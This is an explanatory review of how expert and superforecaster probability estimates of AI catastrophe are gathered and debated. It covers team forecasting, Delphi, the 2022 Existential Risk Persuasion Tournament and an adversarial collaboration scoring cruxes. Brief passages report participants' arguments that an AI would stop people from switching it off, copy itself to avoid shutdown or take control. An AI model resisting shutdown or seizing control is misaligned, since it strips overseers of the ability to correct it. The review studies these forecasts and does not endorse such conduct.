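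The main analysis covers the 280 groups with complete answers, or 1,400 people. The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 first answers. Averaging more first answers would hardly have helped, because the error left after averaging 1,400 is mostly error that the crowd shares. The groups' answers were less biased than the averages of their members' first answers, so a minute of discussion had reduced this shared error.

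Answering a second time doesn't explain this, because on the four questions that the groups hadn't discussed, the revised answers reduced the crowd's error by less than 3%. Navajas and colleagues also simulated seven simple rules that the groups might have followed, such as taking the median or deferring to the most confident member, and the real groups did better than all of them. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 100 students, the students said they had reached agreement mostly by sharing arguments and reasoning together, a description they rated 7.7 out of 10. People aren't always good at describing how they made a decision, but the students' account is consistent with the simpler rules doing worse.

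Discussion brought answers within each group closer together but moved the groups further apart, so it helped to draw on several groups. Averages of revised answers had 26% less error when each answer came from a different group than when whole groups supplied them. One or two group answers were no more accurate than the first answers of the same five or ten people. An organiser with twenty AI experts might therefore do better to hold four separate discussions than one large one, since a persuasive mistake in one discussion couldn't spread to the other three.

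The revised private answers were also more accurate overall than the answers the groups had agreed on, although this varied by question. This gives some support to the IDEA protocol, which ends with a second private estimate, over the Sheffield method, which ends with an estimate the group agrees on. The support is only indirect, because neither the audience nor the students had a trained facilitator or more than a minute per question.

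*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) similarly found that human judges in groups of three or four corrected their mistakes by debating, while weaker AI models did not. Debate evidently corrects mistakes only if the participants can recognise a better argument.

### Forecasters who worked in teams

All of these tasks took minutes, and somebody already knew the answers. A tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, is a better comparison for forecasting. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes its first two years, when the researchers' volunteers forecast 199 events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by 1 January 2012. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned volunteers to work alone, to work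 alone but see how other people's forecasts were distributed, or to join online teams of up to 25. Team members could share news, explain their forecasts and criticise each other's.

Mellers and colleagues scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and what happened. It runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)², or 0.02, if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. The average scores of forecasters who had no training in probability or scenarios were as follows.

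| Forecasters | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, alone | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Year 1, alone but shown others' forecasts | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Year 1, in teams | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Year 2, alone | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Year 2, in teams | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who gives the right answer a 64% chance scores 0.26, and one who gives it a 72% chance scores 0.16. Over the whole first year, team members were more accurate than people who only saw others' forecasts, who were more accurate than people who worked entirely alone. Teams beat lone forecasters again in the second year. Mellers and colleagues write that the results "strongly disconfirm the expectations of pro-independence theorists".

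That goes a little too far, because the scores are for individual forecasters, whereas the usual argument for independence is about the average of their forecasts. The Zurich students showed that individuals can improve without improving the average. But the teams also beat the people who could see others' forecasts and move towards the crowd, so the teams probably gained something from the news and arguments they shared. Team members who commented more were also somewhat more accurate. However, the researchers had given the teams a further advantage by teaching them how to explain forecasts and criticise them constructively. The experiment therefore compares working alone with working in a well-prepared team, which the organiser of a serious expert study could also arrange.

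For the second year, Mellers and colleagues put the top 2% of forecasters into five elite teams of 12 and called them superforecasters. Their average score in the last week of a question was 0.07. Because the researchers had chosen the members for their accuracy, this score doesn't show how much the elite teams contributed. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) covers more than 150,000 forecasts from the same tournament and lists personal qualities, such as open-mindedness, and membership of a collaborative team among the main predictors of accuracy.

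Forecasters working in a team could still all be wrong. One question, opened in September 2011, asked whether government forces would be involved in a deadly confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20% and lowered their estimates over the following weeks. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. A single surprise is little evidence about which method is better, since anyone who gives a lower probability to an unlikely event will do worse when it happens. But AI catastrophe, if it comes, may be a surprise of this kind, and a better average over 199 questions would then be of little help.

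The tournament and the Buenos Aires experiment are evidence against isolating experts throughout, as Cooke's classical model does. Isolation stops errors from spreading but also keeps experts from correcting each other. Organisers can get much of the benefit of both isolation and discussion by collecting private estimates, having several small groups debate separately, and then collecting private estimates again.

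### How well Delphi does

Delphi participants interact less than members of a team discussion because they exchange only what the organisers pass on. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviews experiments comparing Delphi with alternatives. In 12 studies, Delphi groups beat the simple average of judgments from people who had never interacted; they lost in two and tied in two. They beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beat other structured methods.

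If Delphi were no better than a simple average and had an even chance of winning each study without a tie, it would win 12 or more out of 14 less than 1% of the time. With the same even chance against ordinary groups, it would win five or more out of six about 11% of the time, so its advantage over them is much less certain. Counting wins also doesn't measure how large they were or account for disappointing studies that nobody published.

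Woudenberg's earlier review, *An evaluation of Delphi* (1991), was more sceptical. It found no evidence that the method was more accurate than other ways of using people's judgment. Woudenberg thought Delphi's consensus came mainly from pressure to conform, conveyed through the statistical feedback, a criticism close to Sackman's. Neither this review nor Rowe and Wright's found that Delphi was the best structured method. They disagree over whether it is more accurate than a plain average, and Rowe and Wright's count is reasonably good evidence that it is.

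However, this evidence is about a simplified Delphi. Rowe and Wright warn that the typical laboratory version differs from the original in important ways, including how much the panellists know and what feedback they get. According to *The delphi technique as forecasting* (2014), a blog's summary of their review, some experiments asked for quantities such as the diameters of planets, and expert panels tended to gain more from the procedure than novice panels. A proper Delphi study might therefore do better than the experiments suggest. The *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, published with the review, adds that there were few validation studies and that many left out the conditions needed to interpret them.

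These experiments have often tested whether participants should get reasons as well as numbers. Some of the earliest evidence comes from RAND. In *The Delphi Method, IV*, Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970) asked people 20 general-knowledge questions and varied what they saw before revising their answers. Telling people their own percentile in the group had no benefit beyond showing them the median and quartiles. Adding a relevant fact led people to change more of their answers and made the answers significantly more accurate.

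Reasons given by other participants are less likely to be true than facts chosen by the organisers, but they can still improve forecasts. *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting techniques* (Rowe and Wright, 1996) compared different kinds of feedback on forecasts of economic and political events. People who received reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who received statistics, but their changes were more likely to be improvements. Reasons give people some way to judge whether they are wrong, while statistics mainly show them that their forecast is unusual. The advantage of reasons isn't always clear. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, 2015) cites a 2005 experiment by Rowe, Wright and McColl in which statistics and arguments each improved accuracy compared with no feedback. Organisers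 therefore have good grounds to include reasons, but statistics alone may also help.

Rounds of exchange after the first may add little accuracy. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* (2016), people in groups of six estimated proportions and saw each other's answers between rounds. On a scale from 0 to 100, their median error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after the first exchange, but only to 9.8 after the second.

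Much of the later work on Delphi measures agreement instead of accuracy. Meijering and Tobi (2016), in *The effect of controlled opinion feedback on Delphi features*, ran an experiment with real experts and recorded how many dropped out, how far the others changed their minds and how much they came to agree. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (2025) reviews a field in which consensus is usually the goal, and it describes a comparison in which a nine-point rating scale produced the most consensus and a five-point scale the least. If the choice of rating scale can change how much experts seem to agree, their agreement is a poor substitute for accuracy.

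### What may not carry over to AI catastrophe

These results all come from questions with known answers, usually put to people who knew something about the subject. Lorenz and colleagues deliberately excluded questions the students would know nothing about. They found that influence did less harm on easier questions and among more confident people, and suspected that herding would be stronger where no correct answer exists. Navajas and colleagues limit their conclusion to general-knowledge questions, where a group can easily judge whether its answer is right. If someone remembers that the Eiffel Tower is about 80 floors high, the others can see why that helps. An argument that advanced AI would resist being switched off is much harder to check, even given a month.

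Forecasters in the tournament also had advantages that people forecasting AI catastrophe cannot have. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and participants regularly saw their scores, which showed them whether they were overconfident. News arrived as each deadline approached, and team members could share it. In four of the five comparisons between teams and lone forecasters with the same training, the teams' lead was larger in the last week of a question than in the first. For decades, a panel estimating the chance of human extinction by 2100 will be in a position more like the first week than the last.

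Influence helped in the network experiment because people with smaller errors tended to hold firm, probably because they could tell when they knew something. This is the hardest part of the result to carry over to AI catastrophe. An AI researcher might hold firm at 1% or 50% because of good evidence, but also because of a book they published, their employer, or a circle of friends who all think the same. If the experts who hold firm are the less accurate ones, discussion will make the panel's average worse, yet its members will converge just as they would if the average were improving. Organisers can measure how far each expert moved, but they would need the true probability to know whether the less accurate experts moved most.

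## What happened in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) combined several of these methods and applied them to questions whose answers nobody can check yet. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT's release. Superforecasters and domain experts made private estimates, then argued in writing and revised their estimates. At the end, the AI specialists still thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did.

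Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, describes how it began in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). In 2021, he and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose earlier work had identified the superforecasters, looked for systematic estimates of the risks to humanity and couldn't find any. Many people cited the philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120 at about one in six, and of one caused by AI at one in ten. These were one person's estimates, and Karger and Tetlock wanted to know what a large group would say if everyone answered the same carefully defined questions.

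### Design

The tournament had 169 participants. In a post written with the institute about the results on biological risks, Bridget Williams counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Rose Hadshar reverses the numbers in a similar post about AI, but her table shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, so Williams must be right. The experts were volunteers specialising in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and biological threats, and Karger calls them a "convenience sample", not a representative one.

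Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the tournament had 59 questions. Every participant had to estimate the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and also received a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions on subjects such as spending on AI. The organisers spent about six months on definitions. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which in 2022 meant about 800 million people. They defined extinction to include any fall in the population to below 5,000.

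Participants went through four stages and explained their forecasts in writing at each one.

| Stage | What participants did | Whose forecasts they could see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Made their own forecasts | Only their own |
| 2 | Worked in teams of superforecasters or teams of experts, then revised | Those of teammates from their own group |
| 3 | Worked in merged teams of superforecasters and experts, then revised | Those of teammates from both groups |
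| 4 | Reviewed the work of other teams, then revised a last time | Those of other teams as well |

Participants therefore first saw other people's forecasts in the second stage, and superforecasters and experts first saw each other's in the third. Only the first-stage forecasts are private first estimates. Before the two groups met, each person had spent a stage discussing the questions within their own group. This may have helped them find their best arguments, but it also gave them time to become attached to a shared position. As in the Buenos Aires experiment, though, several teams argued separately.

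Most participants didn't know who their teammates were. One of them, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, remembered the team as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". The organisers knew everyone's identity, and Karger read the discussions as they happened. Usernames protect people less than a Delphi summary does, because teammates can follow a username across questions and learn whether its owner is consistently worried or unworried.

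Paying for accuracy on long-run questions was difficult because few people in 2022 would work harder for a bonus in 2100. For shorter-run questions, the organisers set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030. They calculated these with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters the highest expected payment if they report what they really believe. For longer-run questions, the organisers didn't pay participants for their own estimates, but did pay them for closely predicting what the superforecasters and the experts would say.

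Hadshar describes the long-run forecasts as incentivised, but the incentives applied to participants' predictions of other people's forecasts. The medians the institute emphasises come mainly from the unpaid answers, which isn't necessarily a weakness. Someone who thinks the risk is 30% can say so and still earn money by predicting that the superforecasters' median will be 1%, so the payment gives participants no reason to move their own estimates towards the group's.

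The organisers also offered cash prizes for persuasion. Participants chose the winners by voting for the teammates who had written the most useful comments and explanations. The call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, said the explanations should change people's views "in the right direction". Nobody could tell which direction was right on extinction, so the prizes rewarded whatever teammates found useful.

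### The two groups' forecasts

These are the medians for 2100 at the end of the tournament. The last column matters because the group called "domain experts" varies by row.

| Outcome by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio | Experts included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9.05% | 2.2 | All experts |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 | All experts |
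| AI catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 | 30 AI specialists |
| AI extinction | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 | 29 AI specialists |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 | About 10 nuclear specialists |

The two groups also disagreed about the timing of the risk. The AI specialists' median probability of human extinction from AI was 0.02% by 2030, 1.1% by 2050 and 3% by 2100, so more than a third of the risk they saw this century fell before 2050. The superforecasters' medians were 0.0001%, 0.03% and 0.38%, with less than a tenth of the risk before 2050. The ratio between the two groups' medians was largest for 2030, at 200 to 1, although the gap in percentage points was largest for 2100.

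Karger thinks the better measure depends on the decision. For someone who multiplies the probability of extinction by the loss it would cause, the ratio matters most, because the expected loss is eight times as large with the specialists' figure. A government that wants to keep the risk of an AI catastrophe below 5% would care about the level instead. It would see no need to act if it believed the superforecasters' 2.13%, but would have to more than halve the risk if it believed the specialists' 12%. Clancy used the XPT forecasts of biological risks to study whether faster scientific progress is worth its dangers, and called them the "gold standard" for that purpose. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed both Clancy and Karger, says Clancy's results changed a great deal depending on which group's forecasts he used.

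The medians are less certain than their confidence intervals suggest. A commenter on the institute's announcement noticed that the 95% intervals for total extinction risk were narrow. The upper end was only about twice the lower end for the superforecasters, and about three times for the domain experts. Another commenter explained that these intervals show how precisely the study measured the median opinion of such people, not how uncertain any of them were. For the median of 88 answers, a standard interval runs from roughly the 35th answer to the 54th when the answers are ranked by size. If all twenty people in that range wrote 1%, the interval would run from 1% to 1%, even if others on the panel wrote 0.001% and 30%. The interval also doesn't account for any error the whole group shares.

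### AI compared with nuclear war

The institute reports that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. This is true in percentage points, with a gap on extinction of 2.6 points for AI and about half a point for nuclear war. But the ratios between the two groups' forecasts are nearly the same, at 7.9 for AI and 7.4 for nuclear war. The nuclear specialists and superforecasters look close mainly because both thought extinction from nuclear war was very unlikely.

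Superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Dividing a group's median forecast for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives an estimate of how likely the group thought a catastrophe was to kill nearly everyone. The superforecasters' figure is about 2% for nuclear war and 18% for AI, and the AI specialists' figure for AI is 25%. These estimates are crude because the two medians may come from different people, but they suggest that the groups disagreed much more about whether AI would cause a catastrophe than about how bad the catastrophe would be.

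Domain experts and superforecasters gave similar probabilities of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids by 2100, at about 0.004% and 0.0043% respectively. These forecasts count against the explanation that the experts' numbers were higher for other risks because people who study disasters give higher estimates for everything. Both groups could base their forecasts on a long geological record of asteroid impacts, but they had no similar record for AI.

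Participants who gave higher estimates for AI still tended to give higher estimates for biological threats and nuclear weapons, and the institute describes the correlation as high. Karger thinks there could be reasonable grounds for this pattern. Someone might believe that the world is generally fragile, or that advanced AI would make biological and nuclear attacks easier. But he accepts that some participants may be too pessimistic about everything and others too optimistic, and he doesn't think the data can separate these explanations.

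The correlation affects how strong the separate forecasts are as evidence. If most of the variation comes from how fragile each person thinks the world is, a panel's high estimates for AI, nuclear war and pandemics are closer to one finding than to three that support each other. The worry about shared errors therefore applies to one person's answers as well as to answers from different people.

The groups gave different probabilities but had similar priorities. Before and after the tournament, the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on preventing catastrophes. Both groups gave AI the largest share in every case, except that superforecasters put nuclear risk first and AI second when they divided the $50 billion after the tournament. Someone can think AI is less dangerous than nuclear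 war and still spend the next $10,000 on AI risk if they believe other people have neglected it.

### Agreement about the near future

XPT participants who disagreed about whether AI will kill everyone showed little sign of disagreeing about what it will do in the next few years. The organisers compared the third of participants most concerned about AI risk with the third least concerned, and the two groups gave surprisingly similar median forecasts on the 45 shorter-run questions. Participants had answered different selections of these questions, so the comparison for any one question may involve relatively few people, but the pattern held across the whole set.

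Experts and superforecasters disagreed much less about some earlier developments than about extinction. Both groups expected about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030. Superforecasters expected the largest AI training run by 2024 to cost about $35 million, while experts expected about $65 million. Experts expected an advanced AI system to arrive in 2046, and superforecasters expected one in 2060. Experts thought AI would have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and superforecasters thought this would happen by 2050.

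AI specialists and superforecasters differed much more about how such systems would affect the world. The specialists saw a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters put it at 2% to 3%. Karger suggests that many people who expected the same technical progress disagreed about how quickly companies would adopt the technology and how well governments would control it.

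A survey after the tournament also tested this by asking participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that transforms the world just as much. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 1%, compared with 0.225% for their earlier forecasts of AI extinction. The AI specialists' median was 6%, compared with 2%. The two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, because the survey asked about extinction from any cause. But the specialists' median was still six times the superforecasters' when both groups assumed AGI, so different views about when AGI will arrive can explain only part of the gap.

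Worried and unworried people agreed about the near future, so their forecasts for 2024 can't do much to show which of them is right about 2100. Some of the questions have now resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the results.

### How far the forecasts moved

The clearest evidence of movement concerns AI extinction by 2100, for which Karger gives both the private first-stage medians and the final ones.

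| AI extinction by 2100 | First stage | End of tournament |
|---|---|---|
| AI specialists | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| Gap in percentage points | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| Ratio | 12 | 7.9 |

The ratio of the experts' estimate to the superforecasters' fell from 12 to about 8, which suggests that the groups came modestly closer together. The gap in percentage points halved, but this is weaker evidence of convergence. If everyone in both groups had halved their estimate, the gap would have fallen to 2.75 points, almost exactly what happened, and the experts' estimate would still have been twelve times the superforecasters'. The superforecasters also moved down, away from the experts.

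Persuasion might have lowered the experts' median. Karger also mentions the news during those months, when growing attention to AI safety may have reassured some of them. The gap narrowed by a statistically significant amount (p < 0.05) if the forecasts are treated as independent, but participants had spent months reading their teammates' arguments, so Karger puts little weight on the result. He says forecasts also converged somewhat on AI extinction by 2050 and on total extinction risk, but not much overall.

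According to the institute's summary, few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. The median could still fall by half, because one person's change can move a median a long way. Suppose seven experts estimate the risk at 1%, 2%, 3%, 6%, 10%, 20% and 30%. If the expert who said 10% now says 1%, the median falls from 6% to 3%, while the mean falls only from 10.3% to 9%. With 29 AI specialists, it would probably take more than one person to halve the median, but perhaps not many more.

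Dropout makes the changes in forecasts harder to interpret. About 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts left before the end, which would leave roughly 72 superforecasters and 39 experts. Hadshar's final AI medians include 88 superforecasters, so they apparently include the last forecasts of people who had dropped out. Those people couldn't respond to later arguments, so the panel may look more stubborn than it would have without dropout. Karger calls dropout a "big problem" for measuring changes of mind. He suspects that the people who left wouldn't have changed their forecasts much anyway, but nobody can check. He is less worried about the final medians, because the people who stayed changed so little.

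### How much argument took place

Participants wrote more than five million words. Hadshar's summary shows that the teams' explanations covered the main disputes about AI risk. Sceptics argued that progress might slow down, that AI systems would have no ill intent, and that people would refuse to give them control of critical systems. They also pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. This objection is especially strong when extinction is defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors.

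The more worried participants replied that AI could use engineered diseases, nuclear weapons or technologies that don't exist yet, and that it might only have to succeed once. Some thought an AI would have a reason to stop people from switching it off. Others expected governments and companies to hand over control voluntarily because AI would be so much more efficient. Most of these arguments concerned systems that nobody had built, so participants had few facts to judge them by.

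The quality of the discussion varied enormously. Karger saw people thank someone for pointing out a fact they had forgotten, then change their forecasts. He also saw exchanges like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". Sometimes an expert cited Ord's book as the basis for a forecast, a superforecaster replied that this was only one philosopher's opinion, and the discussion made no further progress. The superforecaster's objection was reasonable, but it didn't address the arguments behind Ord's number.

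Participants who commented on the institute's announcement described a slow and tiring process. One had spent about 90 minutes on the first forecast for a single question about pandemics. Teammates often took more than a week to reply, and by then this participant had forgotten the details and had to rely on notes. Most other people's notes seemed hasty and were hard to read. The participant thought teams of three to five would have worked better than a dozen strangers, and that experts should have concentrated on the questions they knew about.

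Another participant had often changed their mind in conversation but doubted that they had ever done so in a comment thread, and kept wanting to set up calls to discuss the disagreements properly. A third suspected that strong team identities had made both sides more stubborn. These recollections come from a few people who cared enough to comment, so they can't show what a typical participant experienced, but they fit the dropout figures and Karger's account of the discussions.

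Slow replies and dropouts limit what the lack of convergence can show. When a long, careful discussion fails to change anyone's mind, that suggests deep disagreement. But when replies take a week and half the experts leave, the discussion might fail for much simpler reasons. Karger replies that critics can always say participants should have spent more time, and that the XPT got more engagement from experts and superforecasters than any earlier study of these risks. The second claim may well be true, but those earlier studies mostly asked people to fill in a survey.

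If he ran the tournament again, Karger would ask fewer questions, guide the disagreements more closely and choose the experts from a clearly defined population. For a later study of nuclear risk, the institute decided to survey 100 experts instead of asking them to debate online for four months. The XPT participants had barely changed their first forecasts, so Karger concluded that first forecasts were worth collecting even without a debate.

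### Reviews and the journal version

The institute published the full results in 2023 as a working paper of more than 700 pages. The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, released *Evaluation 1 of “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2024) in July 2024 and *Evaluation 2 of “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2024) three days later. It later asked the AI model Claude to compare the evaluators' suggestions with the version published in a journal. The resulting document, *Deep Analysis*, is unverified and lists the definition of an expert, the framing of the questions and data sharing among the areas for improvement. In a comment on the institute's announcement, the Unjournal added that, by Claude's assessment, the journal version had not adopted several major suggestions, including a request for more statistical measures and inference.

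The first two criticisms are hard to dispute, and Karger mostly agrees with them. He says the study "largely papered over" the problem of how to ask people about very small probabilities, where even the choice between percentages and odds may matter. More statistical analysis would be most useful for the changes between stages. A test that allowed for teammates influencing each other could show whether the narrowing on AI extinction was more than chance.

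Karger and colleagues published the journal version in 2025 under a more cautious title, which replaces the working paper's "Evidence from a Long-Run Forecasting Tournament" with "initial results" and describes the forecasts as subjective probabilities. They call the two groups "specialists" and "generalists", and acknowledge that even skilled forecasters may be unable to anticipate rare or unprecedented events. The main finding is the same, but they now favour a psychological explanation for it, that participants looked for evidence confirming what they already believed. They also report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts only for the distant future and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

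## What changed when concerned and skeptical forecasters worked together?

The Forecasting Research Institute followed the tournament with a smaller, more intensive study. In April and May 2023, it asked 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were much less worried to work out together why they disagreed. They used adversarial collaboration, a method psychologists had developed for disputes that experiments could settle. After eight weeks, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the skeptical group's was 0.12%.

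### Adversarial collaboration

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed that scientists who disagree design an experiment together. Usually they run separate experiments and criticise each other's. Under his proposal, the opponents agree on a test in advance, and each says which results would change their mind and how they would interpret a result they didn't expect. A neutral arbiter records this so that nobody can later misrepresent what they expected.

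*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) sets out a protocol for joint research by opponents, based on Kahneman's. The opponents accept from the start that the first experiment won't settle the matter, and each side may then propose one more. They publish a joint article, with separate discussions if they still disagree. If one of them refuses to cooperate, the arbiter can publish with the other. An *Erratum* (2001) acknowledged that Edwin Locke had already worked in a similar way with two "antagonists", Gary Latham and Miriam Erez.

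Participants in an adversarial collaboration know whom they disagree with and have to explain their opponents' position as well as their own. In a Delphi study, by contrast, participants see a summary of the answers but not who gave them. An adversarial collaboration also produces a test of the disagreement instead of the median that a Delphi study produces. Because participants can see each other's opinions, the main protection against herding is that each side has come to defend a different view.

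Mellers, Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig tried the method on a puzzle about Linda, an imaginary 31-year-old who studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found that most people think Linda is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman thought people made the mistake because Linda resembles their idea of a feminist bank teller. A later version asked how many women fitted each description. Hertwig thought some people had read "bank tellers and active feminists" in that version as including everyone in either group, as "friends and colleagues" does.

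Hertwig predicted that the mistake would disappear if the question said "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", while Kahneman predicted that it would remain. Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, asked separate groups of students how many of 100 women like Linda fitted one of the descriptions. These are the average answers.

| Experiment | "Bank tellers" | Feminist bank tellers, using "and" | Feminist bank tellers, using "and are" |
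|---|---|---|---|
| 1: students also estimated one other category | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2, proposed by Hertwig: no other category | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 3, proposed by Kahneman: five other categories | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

Kahneman was right in the first and third experiments and Hertwig in the second, a pattern none of the three had expected. Hertwig accepted that ambiguous wording was only one cause of the mistake. Kahneman called the second result "a complete surprise" and accepted that people don't always judge by resemblance, but the two still disagreed about why the other categories mattered. In 2021, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the experiments in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. FORRT lists the outcome as mixed in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in a catalogue of replications.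 For Linda, the mistake appeared again and the results did not support Hertwig's explanation. The mistake did not appear for a second character called James.

Such partial movement seems to be common. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) surveyed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. The scholars rarely gave up their original theory, but they often came away with a more nuanced understanding of the problem. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". These findings may be too favourable, because nobody who had abandoned a collaboration took part.

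A test that both sides agree on can also miss the point of their dispute. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which came out of an adversarial collaboration on theories of consciousness, warns that opponents may have to settle for testing something peripheral, because every theory has to make a prediction about whatever is tested. The paper concerns laboratory experiments, but the problem is worse for AI catastrophe. Nobody can run an experiment on human extinction, so the institute's participants had to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk, and most of these had to resolve by 2030.

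### Eight weeks of work

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the study in full in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (*Risk Analysis*, 2025). They chose the sceptics from tournament participants who had put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 below 1%, given good reasons for their forecasts and worked well with others. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned group, they wanted people likely to put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe above 10%. They started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI.

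An existential catastrophe here means human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse counts as unrecoverable if the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population stays below one million, for at least a million years. This definition is slightly broader than AI extinction but much narrower than most definitions of AI catastrophe. For example, it excludes AI permanently taking control of a world in which billions of people live comfortably.

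The sceptics began by reading arguments for taking AI risk seriously, and most attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Everyone debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had an hour-long video call with someone from the other group, in which both had to summarise the other's view and then suggest cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls. The institute paid participants by the hour, for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

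The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned 33 of these into questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each, and selected four for forecasts that took about an hour. For each crux, participants estimated how likely it was to happen and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it did.

| AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
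|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The gap between the medians fell from about 25 percentage points to about 20, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Six of its members lowered their estimates and none raised them. Five skeptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who only corrected a typing error. The skeptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so it's hard to say that they became more worried as a group.

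The debate may have had little to do with why the concerned group lowered its estimates. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians were starting to talk about AI risk. Three of the six people who lowered their estimates said this growing attention was the reason. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one now thought an AI takeover was more likely to leave people alive, and one gave no reason. There was no comparison group that followed the news but didn't take part in the debate, so we can't tell how much the collaboration itself changed the estimates.

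### How the study scored a crux

A good crux is a question whose answer is uncertain and could change a person's estimate. A war between major powers would alarm the concerned group, but whether one will happen is a poor crux for someone who is sure it won't. Rosenberg and colleagues combined these two requirements in a score called the value of information, which measures how much a person can expect to change their estimate after learning the answer.

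They illustrate it with an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who thinks there is a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. She also thinks there is a 35% chance that, by 2030, AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If that happens, her estimate of the risk will rise to 28%. If it doesn't, her estimate has to fall to 15.7%, because her two possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average out at her present one:

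0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%

Alice's average change is therefore zero, as it must be for any consistent forecaster. If she expected to be more worried in 2030, she should be more worried already. A useful score has to measure the size of the change and ignore its direction. Writing C for the crux and U for the catastrophe, this formula reproduces the score that Rosenberg and colleagues give for Alice:

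value of information = P(C) × D[P(U | C), P(U)] + P(not C) × D[P(U | not C), P(U)]

where D[q, p] = q log₁₀(q/p) + (1 − q) log₁₀[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

P(U | C) is the chance of catastrophe if the crux happens. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a new probability q is from an old probability p. D is 0.0080 for a move from 20% to 28% and 0.0027 for a move from 20% to 15.7%. Alice's score is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, about 0.0045.

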